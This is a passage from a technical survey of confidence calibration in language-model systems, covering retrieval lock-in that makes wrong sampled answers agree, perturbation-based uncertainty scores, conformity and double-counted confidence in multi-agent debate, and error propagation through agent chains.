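Retrieval reduces overconfidence when it raises accuracy more than it raises confidence. In the medical study, the supporting passage raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 40 points and its confidence by 21. The model went from 12 points overconfident to 7 points underconfident, which reduced its calibration error. Such an improvement requires passages that usually contain the right answer and a model that can use them. Even then, confidence can rise too much, as it did in Kale's tests of chatbots with built-in search.

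*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, August 2025) reported an especially large benefit from web search. Models had to guess whether scientists at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had labelled each of 300 statements from its reports with low, medium, high or very high confidence. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and its tendency to guess too high shrank from 0.066 to 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 3. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, that tendency shrank from 0.265 to 0.097. Giving Flash more time to reason without searching generally made it more overconfident.

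However, the IPCC prints these labels at the end of the statements in its public reports, so a search could find the correct label. The task also measures how well a model estimates the scientists' confidence, which is different from knowing whether its own answer is right. The results show that finding the right source helps, but they are weak evidence that search makes a model's own confidence more reliable.

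More direct evidence comes from systems that set a separate confidence threshold after retrieval. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) asked models to judge whether another model's answers were correct. If the judge's uncertainty was low enough, the system kept the verdict. Otherwise the judge read three web search results and judged the answer again, and a second threshold determined whether the system kept the new verdict or abstained. The researchers chose both thresholds together on labelled questions, so the second reflected how often the judge was wrong after reading search results.

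With errors limited to 20% of the verdicts it kept, Qwen3-8B could judge only 7% of one model's answers to Natural Questions without search. With search and the second threshold, it could judge 82%. The average error rate stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. Search made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, and the second threshold could make it abstain in those cases.

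Under a stricter limit of 10%, Qwen3-8B could judge only 2% of the same answers, even with search. The formal guarantee also applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas Badshah and colleagues searched many pairs for the one that kept the most verdicts, which can favour a pair that did well by chance.

The second threshold allows for errors caused by false passages only at the rate seen in the labelled questions, and it doesn't identify the passages themselves. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches on two datasets about three months later. Many of the top results had changed, but the old thresholds still kept errors within the limit. That test covers ordinary changes in search results, but if false pages about a topic became more common, the judge could make more errors while remaining just as confident.

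## The same wrong passage behind every sampled answer

The Osireion is a structure at Abydos in Egypt, directly behind a temple built by the pharaoh Seti I. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, Julka (2026) asked a retrieval system which pharaoh that temple is named after. The system retrieved material about Ramesses II, who completed the temple and built another nearby. It answered "Ramesses II" all five times.

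Sample agreement was therefore 1.0, so a gate based on it would have kept the wrong answer at any threshold. Besides raising a model's confidence in a single answer, as the previous section described, a misleading passage can make repeated answers agree.

### Why agreement stops being evidence

Agreement is informative only if the answers could have differed. A model that guesses from memory often guesses differently each time, so disagreement is a warning. In a RAG system, an answer can change because the model writes something different or because the retriever finds something different. For a question q and an answer r,

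p(r | q) = Σ p(r | q, c) × p(c | q)

where c is a set of passages the retriever might return. For each possible set, the formula multiplies the chance of retrieving it by the chance that the model then answers r. Adding up the results gives the overall chance of that answer.

Suppose the retriever returns passages about Ramesses II 95% of the time and passages about Seti I 5% of the time, and the model repeats whichever name is in the passage. The chance that five answers all name Ramesses II is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the retriever always returns the Ramesses II passages, the chance is 100%, and fifty samples are no more informative than five.

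More generally, if one set of passages c* has probability α, then

p(r | q) ≈ p(r | q, c*)

and the approximation is off by at most 1 − α. When α is close to 1, sampling varies the wording of the answer but not the evidence behind it. Agreement then shows how consistently the model reads those passages. A system that searches once and then samples several answers has an α of exactly 1 by design.

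Julka calls this fault retrieval-state lock-in. The search can repeatedly return nothing, so that the model answers from memory each time, or it can repeatedly return coherent but wrong material, as in the Osireion example. A developer can detect an empty search from the system's logs, but coherent but wrong material is much harder to detect because the search appears to have worked.

### How often wrong answers agree

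Julka compared two retrieval systems. One used dense retrieval, the embedding search described earlier. The other used a knowledge graph, a network of entities, such as people and places, joined by labelled relations. This system searched the graph for the question's entities, followed their links to find relevant passages, and fell back on dense retrieval when the match was weak. The two systems were about equally accurate, with no statistically detectable difference on any dataset.

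GPT-4o-mini answered every question five times, and the system repeated the search each time. Julka counted a wrong answer as a silent error if all five samples meant the same thing and their embeddings showed no measurable spread.

| Dataset | Questions | Silent share of errors, dense | Silent share of errors, graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical, yes/no/maybe) | 100 | 84% | 67% |
| RealMedQA (clinical) | 230 | 9% | 8% |
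| HotpotQA | 250 | 59% | 46% |
| HotpotQA, shared collection | 250 | 45% | 18% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 250 | 79% | 55% |
| MuSiQue | 100 | 51% | 42% |
| All errors | | 59% | 42% |

For the graph system, the share ranged from 8% to 55% on the datasets with free-text answers. It was higher on PubMedQA, at 67%, probably in part because five samples are more likely to agree when there are only three possible answers. The RealMedQA figures are based on just 11 and 12 errors.

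Under a looser definition of silence, which only requires the five answers to mean the same thing, the shares rise to 67% for dense retrieval and 52% for the graph system.

Agreement still had some value as a confidence score, since the spread of the graph system's answers predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, depending on the dataset. But no threshold can separate silent errors from unanimous right answers. A gate that keeps unanimous answers can catch at most 58% of the graph system's errors and 41% of the dense system's. These percentages are upper limits on s, the share of wrong answers that the gate escalates in the cascade formula from the section on grading, however good the fallback is.

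Some of this agreement could be luck. A model that gives its favourite answer 70% of the time has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of giving it five times in a row. To test this, Julka drew 20 samples for 100 of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions with dense retrieval. 68% of the errors were still silent, compared with 79% in the main run with five samples.

Dense retrieval also returned more similar passages across runs on every dataset, which fits its higher share of silent errors. In a separate run of the graph system on the shared HotpotQA collection, wrong answers varied less when the retrieved passages overlapped more. The rank correlation was only −0.24, which modestly supports the proposed mechanism.

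GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also assigned most of the correctness labels, by comparing the answers with reference answers. If it wrongly rejected a correct answer that appeared in all five samples, that answer could count as a silent error. A second judge, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with 92% to 99% of the labels on the free-text datasets, and the main contrasts held under its labels. No medical expert checked the clinical answers.

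### Unanimous errors with other causes

The silent-error shares are upper bounds on lock-in, because a model can repeat a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to retrieval. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions without retrieval. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's default answer. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more.

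Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors were inconsistent and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation, so the low figures are largely a result of that selection. Other scores, including token probabilities and classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, also did worse on these errors, and that result is more informative.

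A second model can help detect these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of those questions, far less overlap than between the rubric judges described earlier. Adding a classifier trained on a second model's activations improved detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons. In a RAG system, though, both models might read the same misleading passage, a case Tan and colleagues didn't test.

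Julka used the retrieval logs to narrow down the causes of the graph system's 141 silent errors. Search records existed for 89 of them, and all 89 searches had returned something. Even if the 52 unrecorded searches had all been empty, 63% of the silent errors would still have followed a search that found something. Empty searches are therefore an unlikely explanation for most silent errors in normal use, but this doesn't prove that the retrieved material caused them.

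When Julka switched off the fallback to dense retrieval, along with several other components, accuracy on the clinical questions fell from 94.6% to 67.0%. In all 48 silent errors, the search returned nothing and the model then gave the same answer from memory five times. The AUROC of answer spread fell to 0.23, so unanimous answers were now more likely to be wrong than varied ones.

Asking the model directly worked much better in this case. When Julka asked GPT-4o-mini for the probability that each saved answer was right, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.89. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the normal graph system, the same prompt gave an AUROC of 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

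Adding random variation to a search may not help. In the same stress test, Julka made the choice of passages more random, which reduced their average overlap between runs from 0.67 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the number of silent errors stayed at 24. All of them came from empty graph searches, so the test doesn't show whether more varied passages would reduce silent errors caused by coherent but wrong material.

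### Checking the answers, the evidence and the search

Julka's remedy is to keep three scores separate instead of relying on agreement alone. In each case, a higher score means more risk.

- **Answers:** how widely the embeddings of the five answers spread, after removing the part they share with the question. An answer passes if its spread is no higher than the dataset's median.
- **Evidence:** whether the retrieved passages support the answer. A language classifier marks each passage as supporting it, contradicting it or neither, and an answer passes at 0.5 or below.
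- **Retrieval state:** whether the graph connects the question's entities to the answer's. An answer passes at 0.5 or below, and fails if the score can't be calculated.

If K is the number of passages, E the number that support the answer and C the number that contradict it, the evidence score is

(1 − (E − C)/K) / 2

The score is 0 if every passage supports the answer, 1 if every passage contradicts it, and 0.5 if none does either.

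When an answer has a single matching entity, the graph score is 1 − 0.4^d, where d is the difference between the length of the path to that entity and the length the question should require. A path of the expected length scores 0, while one that is a step too long or too short scores 0.6 and fails.

The Osireion answer passed the first check because all five samples agreed. It also passed the graph check, with a score of 0.44, because the graph linked Ramesses II to the temple. It failed the evidence check with the worst possible score of 1 because the classifier judged that every retrieved passage contradicted the answer. A gate that compared the answer with its passages would have caught this error.

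The rule certifies an answer only if it passes all three checks. Of the graph system's 1,117 answers, 86 (7.7%) passed, and 79 of those (91.9%) were right, compared with 69.7% when the system accepts every answer.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all answers | Certified | Certified and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 73.0% | 0 | 0 |
| RealMedQA | 94.6% | 48 | 48 |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 6 | 5 |
| HotpotQA, shared collection | 66.5% | 26 | 21 |
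| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.9% | 4 | 4 |
| MuSiQue | 39.4% | 2 | 1 |

The comparison with 69.7% makes the rule look better than it is, because more than half of the certified answers came from RealMedQA, where nearly every answer was right anyway. Picking the same number of answers at random from each dataset would have given an accuracy of about 81%, so the rule added 11 percentage points rather than 22. The perfect result on RealMedQA is also weaker than it looks, because 48 answers drawn at random from that dataset would all be right about one time in 20, and Julka had tuned the graph score on it.

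On the other datasets, 31 of 38 certified answers were right (82%), compared with about 64% for a random choice with the same mix. This is an improvement, but the sample is small.

The rule certifies so little partly because the evidence and graph checks fail many good answers. At least half of all answers passed the first check, because its threshold is the median, but only 86 of those also passed the other two. The evidence and graph checks therefore flagged about 85% of all answers with a low spread, compared with 95% of the silent errors (134 of 141). Yes/no answers can't pass the graph check, because they don't name an entity to look for.

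A certified answer can still be wrong. When asked which country skipped the 1991 Baltic Cup, the system answered Estonia, but the reference answer was Belarus. The five samples agreed, the classifier found support in the passages, and the graph contained a path between the right kinds of entity, so neither the evidence check nor the graph check raised a warning. Such a path can use the wrong relation, such as taking part in a tournament instead of skipping it. Julka proposes also checking the relation, but has not tested this.

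As a gate in a cascade, the rule would escalate 92.3% of questions. It would save money only if running the first system, including the five samples and the checks, cost less than 7.7% as much as the fallback. It makes more sense where a wrong answer would do serious harm and a person can review the answers it doesn't certify. About 68% of those answers were right, so a system shouldn't discard them.

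All of these figures come from one retrieval framework and one answering model, on at most 250 questions per dataset. Retrieval faults may be more common with real collections, because most of the benchmarks supply a small pool of candidate passages. When Julka tested dense retrieval on 143 questions, the right passage was in the top ten for every question with pools of only ten passages, but for only 55% of them with the full collection of 2,489.

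### Changing the search to bring back disagreement

Another remedy is to change the search deliberately and check whether the answer stays the same. Rewording alone can have a large effect. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) found that changing the structure of the prompt changed a model's answer to more than half of the questions in a medical benchmark, even though overall accuracy hardly changed. With retrieval, a reworded prompt can also bring back different documents, making answers even less consistent. This inconsistency is a nuisance for users, but it can be used to calculate a confidence score.

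Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, built a method called R2C on this idea. It is for systems that alternate between reasoning and searching, so that each search affects the next one:

1. The system answers the question normally, and R2C records each step.
2. R2C picks one of three changes at random. It can reword a search query, tell the model to treat what it has found so far as unhelpful and search again, or ask the model to check its final answer against a summary of the documents.
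3. The system continues from that point to a new final answer.
4. After ten such runs, the confidence score is the share of new answers that match the original.

This is ordinary sample agreement, except that the runs no longer have to depend on the same evidence.

Soudani and colleagues compared R2C with three other ways of producing the ten answers. They used Qwen2.5-7B in five search systems, with 500 questions from each of three datasets:

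| How the new answers are produced | Different documents per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all retrieved documents, rewrite only the ending | 5.8 | 0.706 |
| Start again from the question | 15.4 | 0.743 |
| Cut the original run at a random step and continue | 16.4 | 0.765 |
| R2C | 24.7 | 0.820 |

The method that kept the documents fixed had the lowest AUROC of the four, as expected from the argument about fixed evidence. But the methods differ in more than the number of documents. R2C also tells the model to criticise its own work, which could improve the score even if the search returned the same documents. In one of the search systems, asking the model to check its answer worked better on its own than the mixture of all three changes. That same system was an exception to the overall pattern on MuSiQue, where keeping the documents fixed gave an AUROC of 0.813, compared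 with 0.758 for R2C.

Soudani and colleagues also used the scores to decide when to abstain. With R2C, the system made the right choice on 80.3% of questions, either answering correctly or abstaining when its answer would have been wrong. The best alternative reached 75.4%. These systems answered only about 28% of questions correctly, so always abstaining would have been right about 72% of the time, about eight points less than R2C.

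R2C needed only three extra runs to match what the two best alternatives achieved with ten, and it generated about 700 tokens instead of 1,700. The token count leaves out the additional searches. The tests also covered only short answers, where it is easy to tell whether two answers match.

Changing the query can also create disagreement when the original answer was right. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), a study of systems that search in several steps, reports that the further reworded queries drifted in meaning from the originals, the more often the search missed the right document. A gate using R2C might then escalate a correct answer because the new query was poor. Operators can check for this by measuring how often correct answers lose confidence after the query is changed.

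Some errors will survive rewording. In the Osireion example, dense retrieval also gave Ramesses II, although it searched differently from the graph system. Julka suggests a more targeted change, hiding the entity that dominates the search results and running the search again. If the answer changes once Ramesses II is hidden, it depended on that material. Julka has not tested this procedure, and hiding an entity would also remove the evidence for a correct answer, so a changed answer would justify further checking but would not prove an error.

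## Debating agents that grow more confident together

In multi-agent debate, several agents (separate language models or copies of one) answer a question independently, read one another's answers, and then answer again. Developers hope that an agent with the right answer will persuade the others. But once the agents have read one another's answers, their agreement no longer counts as several independent opinions. The same is true of agreement among five samples based on one misleading passage. The agents' confidence can also rise without any new evidence.

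### Both sides expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each one, the model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. From the rebuttal on, it could read all the earlier speeches but not the one its opponent was writing at the same time. There were 60 debates in each of four set-ups:

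| Set-up | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, with estimates visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies, with a prompt stating that the odds are exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

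Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, but two estimates of 83% add up to 166%. Prasad and Nguyen call high confidence on both sides a logical impossibility. That is slightly too strong for a single debate, because each model had read its own latest speech but not its opponent's, and two sensible forecasters with different information can both put their chances above 50%. But 60 debates produce 120 estimates and only 60 wins, so calibrated estimates would average 50% regardless of which sides the judges preferred. The average of 83.3% is 33 points too high.

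The timing may explain some of the excess confidence, because each model gave its estimate right after making its case and before reading the reply. But a good forecaster would allow for that reply. Telling the models the odds removed the average excess at the start, although Gemini 2.0 Flash still opened at 36% and GPT-4o mini at 57%. Even so, confidence then rose by seven points.

These models had to defend the same side throughout, so the experiment measured their confidence in winning rather than their confidence in a factual answer. An agent in a question-answering system can change its answer, and the change may be an improvement.

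### Second thoughts and conformity

An agent that switches to a peer's answer may be conforming, or it may be so unsure that it would have switched if someone had simply asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these possibilities. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent then reconsidered its first answer under three conditions:

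- **Alone**, seeing only its own earlier answer.
- **With its peers' answers**, but none of their reasoning.
- **With its peers' answers and reasoning.**

The conditions ran separately, so nothing from one carried over to another. Hao and colleagues counted a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopted a peer's answer when it saw the bare answers. With five agents and 1,040 questions, there were 5,200 cases:

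| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning as well | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the 3,277 answers they kept, they switched 29.3% (960) to a peer's answer based on that answer alone. If Hao and colleagues had counted every change after an agent saw its peers' answers, they would have found 2,436 changes, but in more than half of those cases the agent also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone.

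The figure of 960 may still be somewhat high. On another benchmark, three identical calls to GPT-4o disagreed in 22% of pairs, so an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on a second run. The rates also vary widely between models. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

Exchanging reasoning made the group's final answer no more accurate than reconsidering alone. A majority vote was right on 76.2% of the 4,900 questions before any reconsideration and on 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone. It was also right on 77.35% after they read one another's reasoning, which took 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 wrong majorities but made 107 correct ones wrong. Individual agents did become more accurate on the disputed questions, from 42.2% to 45.9%.

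### Counting the same evidence twice

A vote produces an answer, and a gate also needs a score. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, study how to get one from two agents. If the agents agree, with confidences c₁ and c₂, the simplest formula is

combined confidence = c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

Two agents at 80% give 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. The formula is correct if the question has two possible answers that were equally likely beforehand, and if each agent's errors are independent of the other's. The next table shows what happens on 1,000 such questions, and what happens if both agents repeat the same source instead:

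| | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 640 | 40 | 320 | 94% |
| Same source | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% |

If both agents use the same source, the second adds no evidence, and the right confidence is still 80%. A shared prior causes the same mistake. If the answer to 80% of the questions is "yes" and both agents know only that, each will state 80% confidence and the formula will again return 94%.

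Suppose a later gate keeps answers that score at least 0.9 and escalates the rest. With one agent at 0.8, the gate escalates all 1,000 questions. With two agents and a combined score of 0.94, it keeps all 1,000 answers, so the 200 wrong ones never reach the fallback. Adding a third agent that repeats the source raises the score to 0.985 but corrects none of the 200 errors.

This can happen even when agents don't share a document. Models that never interact still make many of the same mistakes, and debate makes their answers more dependent on each other because agents can adopt a peer's reasoning. If the system counts the resulting agreement as independent support, it counts the same argument twice.

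Elahi and colleagues correct for this by discounting the combined confidence. They convert each agent's confidence c to log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), add the two values, multiply the sum by a weight w, and convert the result back to a probability. For two agents at 80%, the sum is 2.77. A w of 1 gives 94%, and a w of 0.5 gives 80%, as if the agents shared a single piece of evidence. They fitted w on labelled questions in 120 settings, covering different pairs of models, datasets and confidence scores. The fitted w was below 1 in 118 settings, with a median of 0.65, which lowers the 94% to 86%. For their main method, the discount reduced average ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence.

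The discount rescales the scores but leaves their order almost unchanged, so like other forms of recalibration, it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a system receives both the 1,000 questions with independent agents and the 1,000 with a shared source. The agents agree on 1,680 of them and are right on 1,440 of those, or 86%. A discounted score of 86% is therefore well calibrated overall, but too low for the independent agreements and too high for the shared ones. A gate can't separate the two groups unless the system also records which sources and arguments each agent used.

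### Sharing confidence during the debate

Agents could give more weight to peers who are more likely to be right if confidence scores helped identify those peers, but raw scores help very little. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents stated an average confidence of 99.5% on right answers and 97.2% on wrong ones. Overall, their confidence averaged about 99%, but they were right 75% of the time. Any peer that accepted those scores would regard almost every answer as certain.

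*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model that treats an agent's belief as a tally of votes. Suppose an agent starts with six votes for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents just like itself and adds a vote for each. On average, three of the five are right, which makes the tally nine to six, still 60%. The extra votes make the agent's belief harder to shift, but on average they don't make it more accurate.

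If agents weight each vote by the peer's confidence, the result can change. These figures use the average numbers of right and wrong answers:

| Average confidence, right answers | Average confidence, wrong answers | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 62.6% |
| 0.995 | 0.972 (as GPT-4o stated) | 60.2% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 57.4% |

Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer rises on average if more confident answers are more likely to be right. Their model leaves out the agents' arguments, so it describes how agents count opinions but not whether they can recognize a good reason.

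In practice, sharing confidence helped in several experiments. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, built ConfMAD, in which two agents show each other their answers, reasons and confidence over three rounds. At the end, the system takes the more confident agent's answer. This table gives accuracy for GPT-4o mini debating Phi-4, with confidence based on token probabilities. The last column uses Platt scaling, fitted separately for each model:

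| Dataset | Better model alone | Debate without confidence | Debate with raw confidence | Debate with recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 78.2% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 83.5% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 71.8% | 73.8% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| MATH | 73.0% | 75.5% | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| BIGGSM (long calculations) | 76.0% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 74.7% |

Recalibration mattered a lot on MMLU and BIGGSM but hardly at all on the other two benchmarks. Lin and Hooi looked at MMLU cases where the agents disagreed, only one was right, and their confidence scores differed. Before debate, the right agent had the higher raw score in 61% of these cases. After one round, it had the higher raw score in only 27 of 99, so picking the more confident agent would have been much worse than tossing a coin. With recalibration, the right agent had the higher score in 57% of the remaining cases. Some of the drop in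 raw scores' accuracy is probably due to selection, since easily persuaded agents have already agreed by then, and many of the remaining disagreements involve a wrong agent that was too confident to change its answer.

The comparison with ordinary debate slightly overstates ConfMAD's advantage, because a majority vote between two agents that disagree must be settled at random, while ConfMAD can use their confidence, which carries some information. Tie-breaking can't explain all of the improvement, though, because GPT-4o mini's own final answers on MMLU were right 83.3% of the time in the recalibrated debate, compared with 80.6% when the agents shared no confidence.

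Elahi and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they ran their own implementation of ConfMAD on pairs of smaller open models. Its F1 score was about 4 points higher than the best single agent's on MMLU, but 3 to 8 points lower on the other four datasets, which covered yes/no reading questions, hate speech and the stance a text takes. Ordinary debate did about as badly on those tasks, so sharing confidence neither caused nor prevented the losses.

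In their own method, each agent keeps its original answer unless debate raises its confidence by more than a learned amount, and only then does the system combine the two agents' answers and scores. On the yes/no reading questions, they measured average accuracy as the system dropped more and more of its least confident answers. With token probabilities, the method raised this average by 11 points over the best single agent, while ordinary debate lowered it by 1.6. Final answers improved much less, with changes in F1 between −0.9 and +3.4 points across the five datasets, so the method mainly provides a better confidence score for a later gate.

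Zhu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train the agents, which ran on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They rewarded the agents for stating high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong, and for reaching the right answer after reading their peers' answers and confidence. On GSM8K, ordinary debate between five Qwen agents scored 84.7%, a simple vote scored 90.8%, and the trained agents scored 91.0%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions that the agents hadn't trained on, the trained Llama agents scored 35.2%, compared with 29.0% for a vote.

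Much of that gain came from learning to choose among answers. A version trained the same way but without the confidence reward, and given more varied first answers, scored 35.0% on GPQA. When both versions started from varied answers, the confidence reward helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of about 1.4 points.

A system could also let agents read only answers whose confidence is above a threshold. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, argue that this can make conformity worse, because the filter passes on the answers of a confidently wrong majority and hides those of an unsure agent that is right. They instead train a controller to choose which peers each agent reads, based on how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. They report higher accuracy than existing debate methods while using fewer tokens.

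### When an exchange corrects an error

Whether a debate corrects an error or spreads it depends mostly on whether any agent has the right answer, how many agents support that answer, and whether the others can tell a sound argument from one that only seems plausible.

Hao and colleagues took 250 cases in which an agent had answered wrongly and kept its answer when reconsidering alone, then showed the agent four peer answers and varied how many were right. The agent ended up right 5.6% of the time when none of the peer answers was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were, and 89.2% when three were. But in the ordinary debates, 49% of such agents had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% had a majority of right peers.

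Starting a debate with more varied answers makes it more likely that at least one agent is right. When Zhu and colleagues drew ten answers and started the debate with the five most varied, the share of Qwen debates with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91%.

Researchers disagree about whether peers mislead more easily than they correct. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) conclude that they do in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. Counts from Hao and colleagues show that the result depends on how the comparison is made. Among agents that kept their answers when alone, bare peer answers misled 20% of the right ones and corrected 19% of the wrong ones. Excluding wrong agents that had no right peer raises the corrected share to 38%. A further adjustment for how many peers backed each agent's first answer gives 33% corrected and 24% misled. This suggests that the agents had some ability to recognize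 a right answer, but the wrong ones often had no peer who offered one.

In another experiment, Hao and colleagues found that models adopted a peer's wrong answer more often when it came with a plausible but false argument. They showed each model a correct answer, presented as its own earlier one, and the peer's wrong answer, using 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64% of cases when it saw only the answer and in 87% when it also saw the argument. The rates rose from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. A few paragraphs of filler saying that the answer fitted the question well, with no reasoning, raised GPT-4o's rate from 64% to 78% but lowered DeepSeek's from 20% to 12%. The false arguments were longer than the bare answers, so length may have contributed to the increase.

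Debate did much better on questions where agents could check one another's work. Vamosi and Forkert (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, used 10,112 yes/no questions about cause and effect whose answers follow from a stated causal model. One agent answers and the other looks for flaws. If they disagree, they exchange up to two more messages. Debate raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 84.2% to 89.4% and that of a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size from 78.0% to 87.5%. In one example, DeepSeek concluded that talent affects effort from a correlation of −0.66 between talent and hard work among students at elite institutions. Qwen replied that selective admission alone would produce that correlation, and DeepSeek changed its answer.

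In 577 cases, or 5.7% of all questions, debate corrected a wrong answer that the first agent had given with more than 90% confidence. A confidence gate at 90% would have kept all of these answers without consulting the second agent. The count leaves out any confident correct answers that debate made wrong, and Vamosi and Forkert don't report how many confident errors remained after debate. They also didn't test an agent reconsidering alone, so reconsidering may explain some of the corrections.

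The agents in these debates were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, and the prompt had told the first agent to be self-confident. Agents switched to their opponent's answer more often when the opponent was more confident, though Vamosi and Forkert couldn't tell whether the agents were responding to the score or to a better argument. After switching, agents were often more confident in the new answer than they had been in their own. A gate that uses the final score would therefore get high scores both after a switch to the right answer and after a switch to a wrong one.

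### Errors passed down a chain

In many systems, the agents don't debate. One gathers facts, the next analyses them, and another writes a report, each working from the previous one's output. An error can then pass through the whole chain without any agent challenging it.

Lin and colleagues point out in their survey that calibrated scores for each step don't give a calibrated score for the whole chain. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 35% (0.9¹⁰) when errors are independent, but 90% when the steps always succeed or fail together. The ten scores are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them which figure applies. Lin and colleagues also tested agents that took up to 50 steps, and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

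Errors also become harder to recognize as agents rework them. If a research agent reports sales of $80 million instead of $8 million, a checker can look up the number. But if an analyst agent turns that figure into "rapid growth", and a writer agent turns that into advice to expand, there is no longer a number to look up. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured this effect in a four-stage chain. GPT-4o's ability to detect false statements fell by 21.1 percentage points from the first stage to the last, and 23.7% of the false statements escaped detection entirely. Once an error had become part of the narrative at the third stage, it had an 89.3% chance of escaping detection at the fourth.

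Gates between the stages cut the share of surviving errors by 42.2 percentage points compared with a single gate at the end, using the same checking tools. But more gates also mean more false alarms. If three gates each wrongly stop 5% of good work, independently of one another, together they stop about 14%.

*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it found that false statements became less common from one agent to the next. But factual accuracy and response quality also fell. The paper describes a trade-off in which agents lose information as they suppress errors. It also uses rules and a model to count false statements, so if errors become harder to detect as agents rewrite them, some of the decline could come from missed errors.

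A system that wants to estimate the risk at the end of a chain has to allow for agents that catch errors as well as agents that repeat them. Some earlier methods assume that a riskier input can only make the next agent's output riskier. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, drop that assumption. For an agent that receives one message, they estimate

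log-odds of error = b + (1 − r) × d₀ + r × d₁

Here b comes from the receiving agent's own uncertainty, and r is the estimated risk that the sender was wrong. The numbers d₀ and d₁ are the effects of the exchange if the sender was right or wrong, respectively. A trained network estimates both from the text of the exchange. If the receiver seems to have accepted the message uncritically, d₁ should be positive, but if it spotted a flaw, d₁ can be negative.

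Suppose the receiver's own uncertainty suggests a 20% risk, so b is −1.39, and the network estimates d₀ = −1 and d₁ = 2. The receiver's risk falls to 11% if the sender is reliable (r = 0.1) and rises to 50% if it is unreliable (r = 0.8). This updated risk then serves as r for the next agent in the chain.

Ganguly and colleagues tested this method on systems of four small Qwen3 agents. It predicted errors in the final answer with an average AUROC about 0.05 higher than an existing method that treats inherited risk as pure contamination. In the chains, average AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.655 when the method carried risk forward from earlier agents instead of using only the last sender's own uncertainty. That is still too low for a gate that has to keep errors rare without discarding many good answers. The method also needs the receiver's output before it can score an exchange, so it can identify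 which step to rerun or escalate but can't stop a bad message before the next agent reads it.
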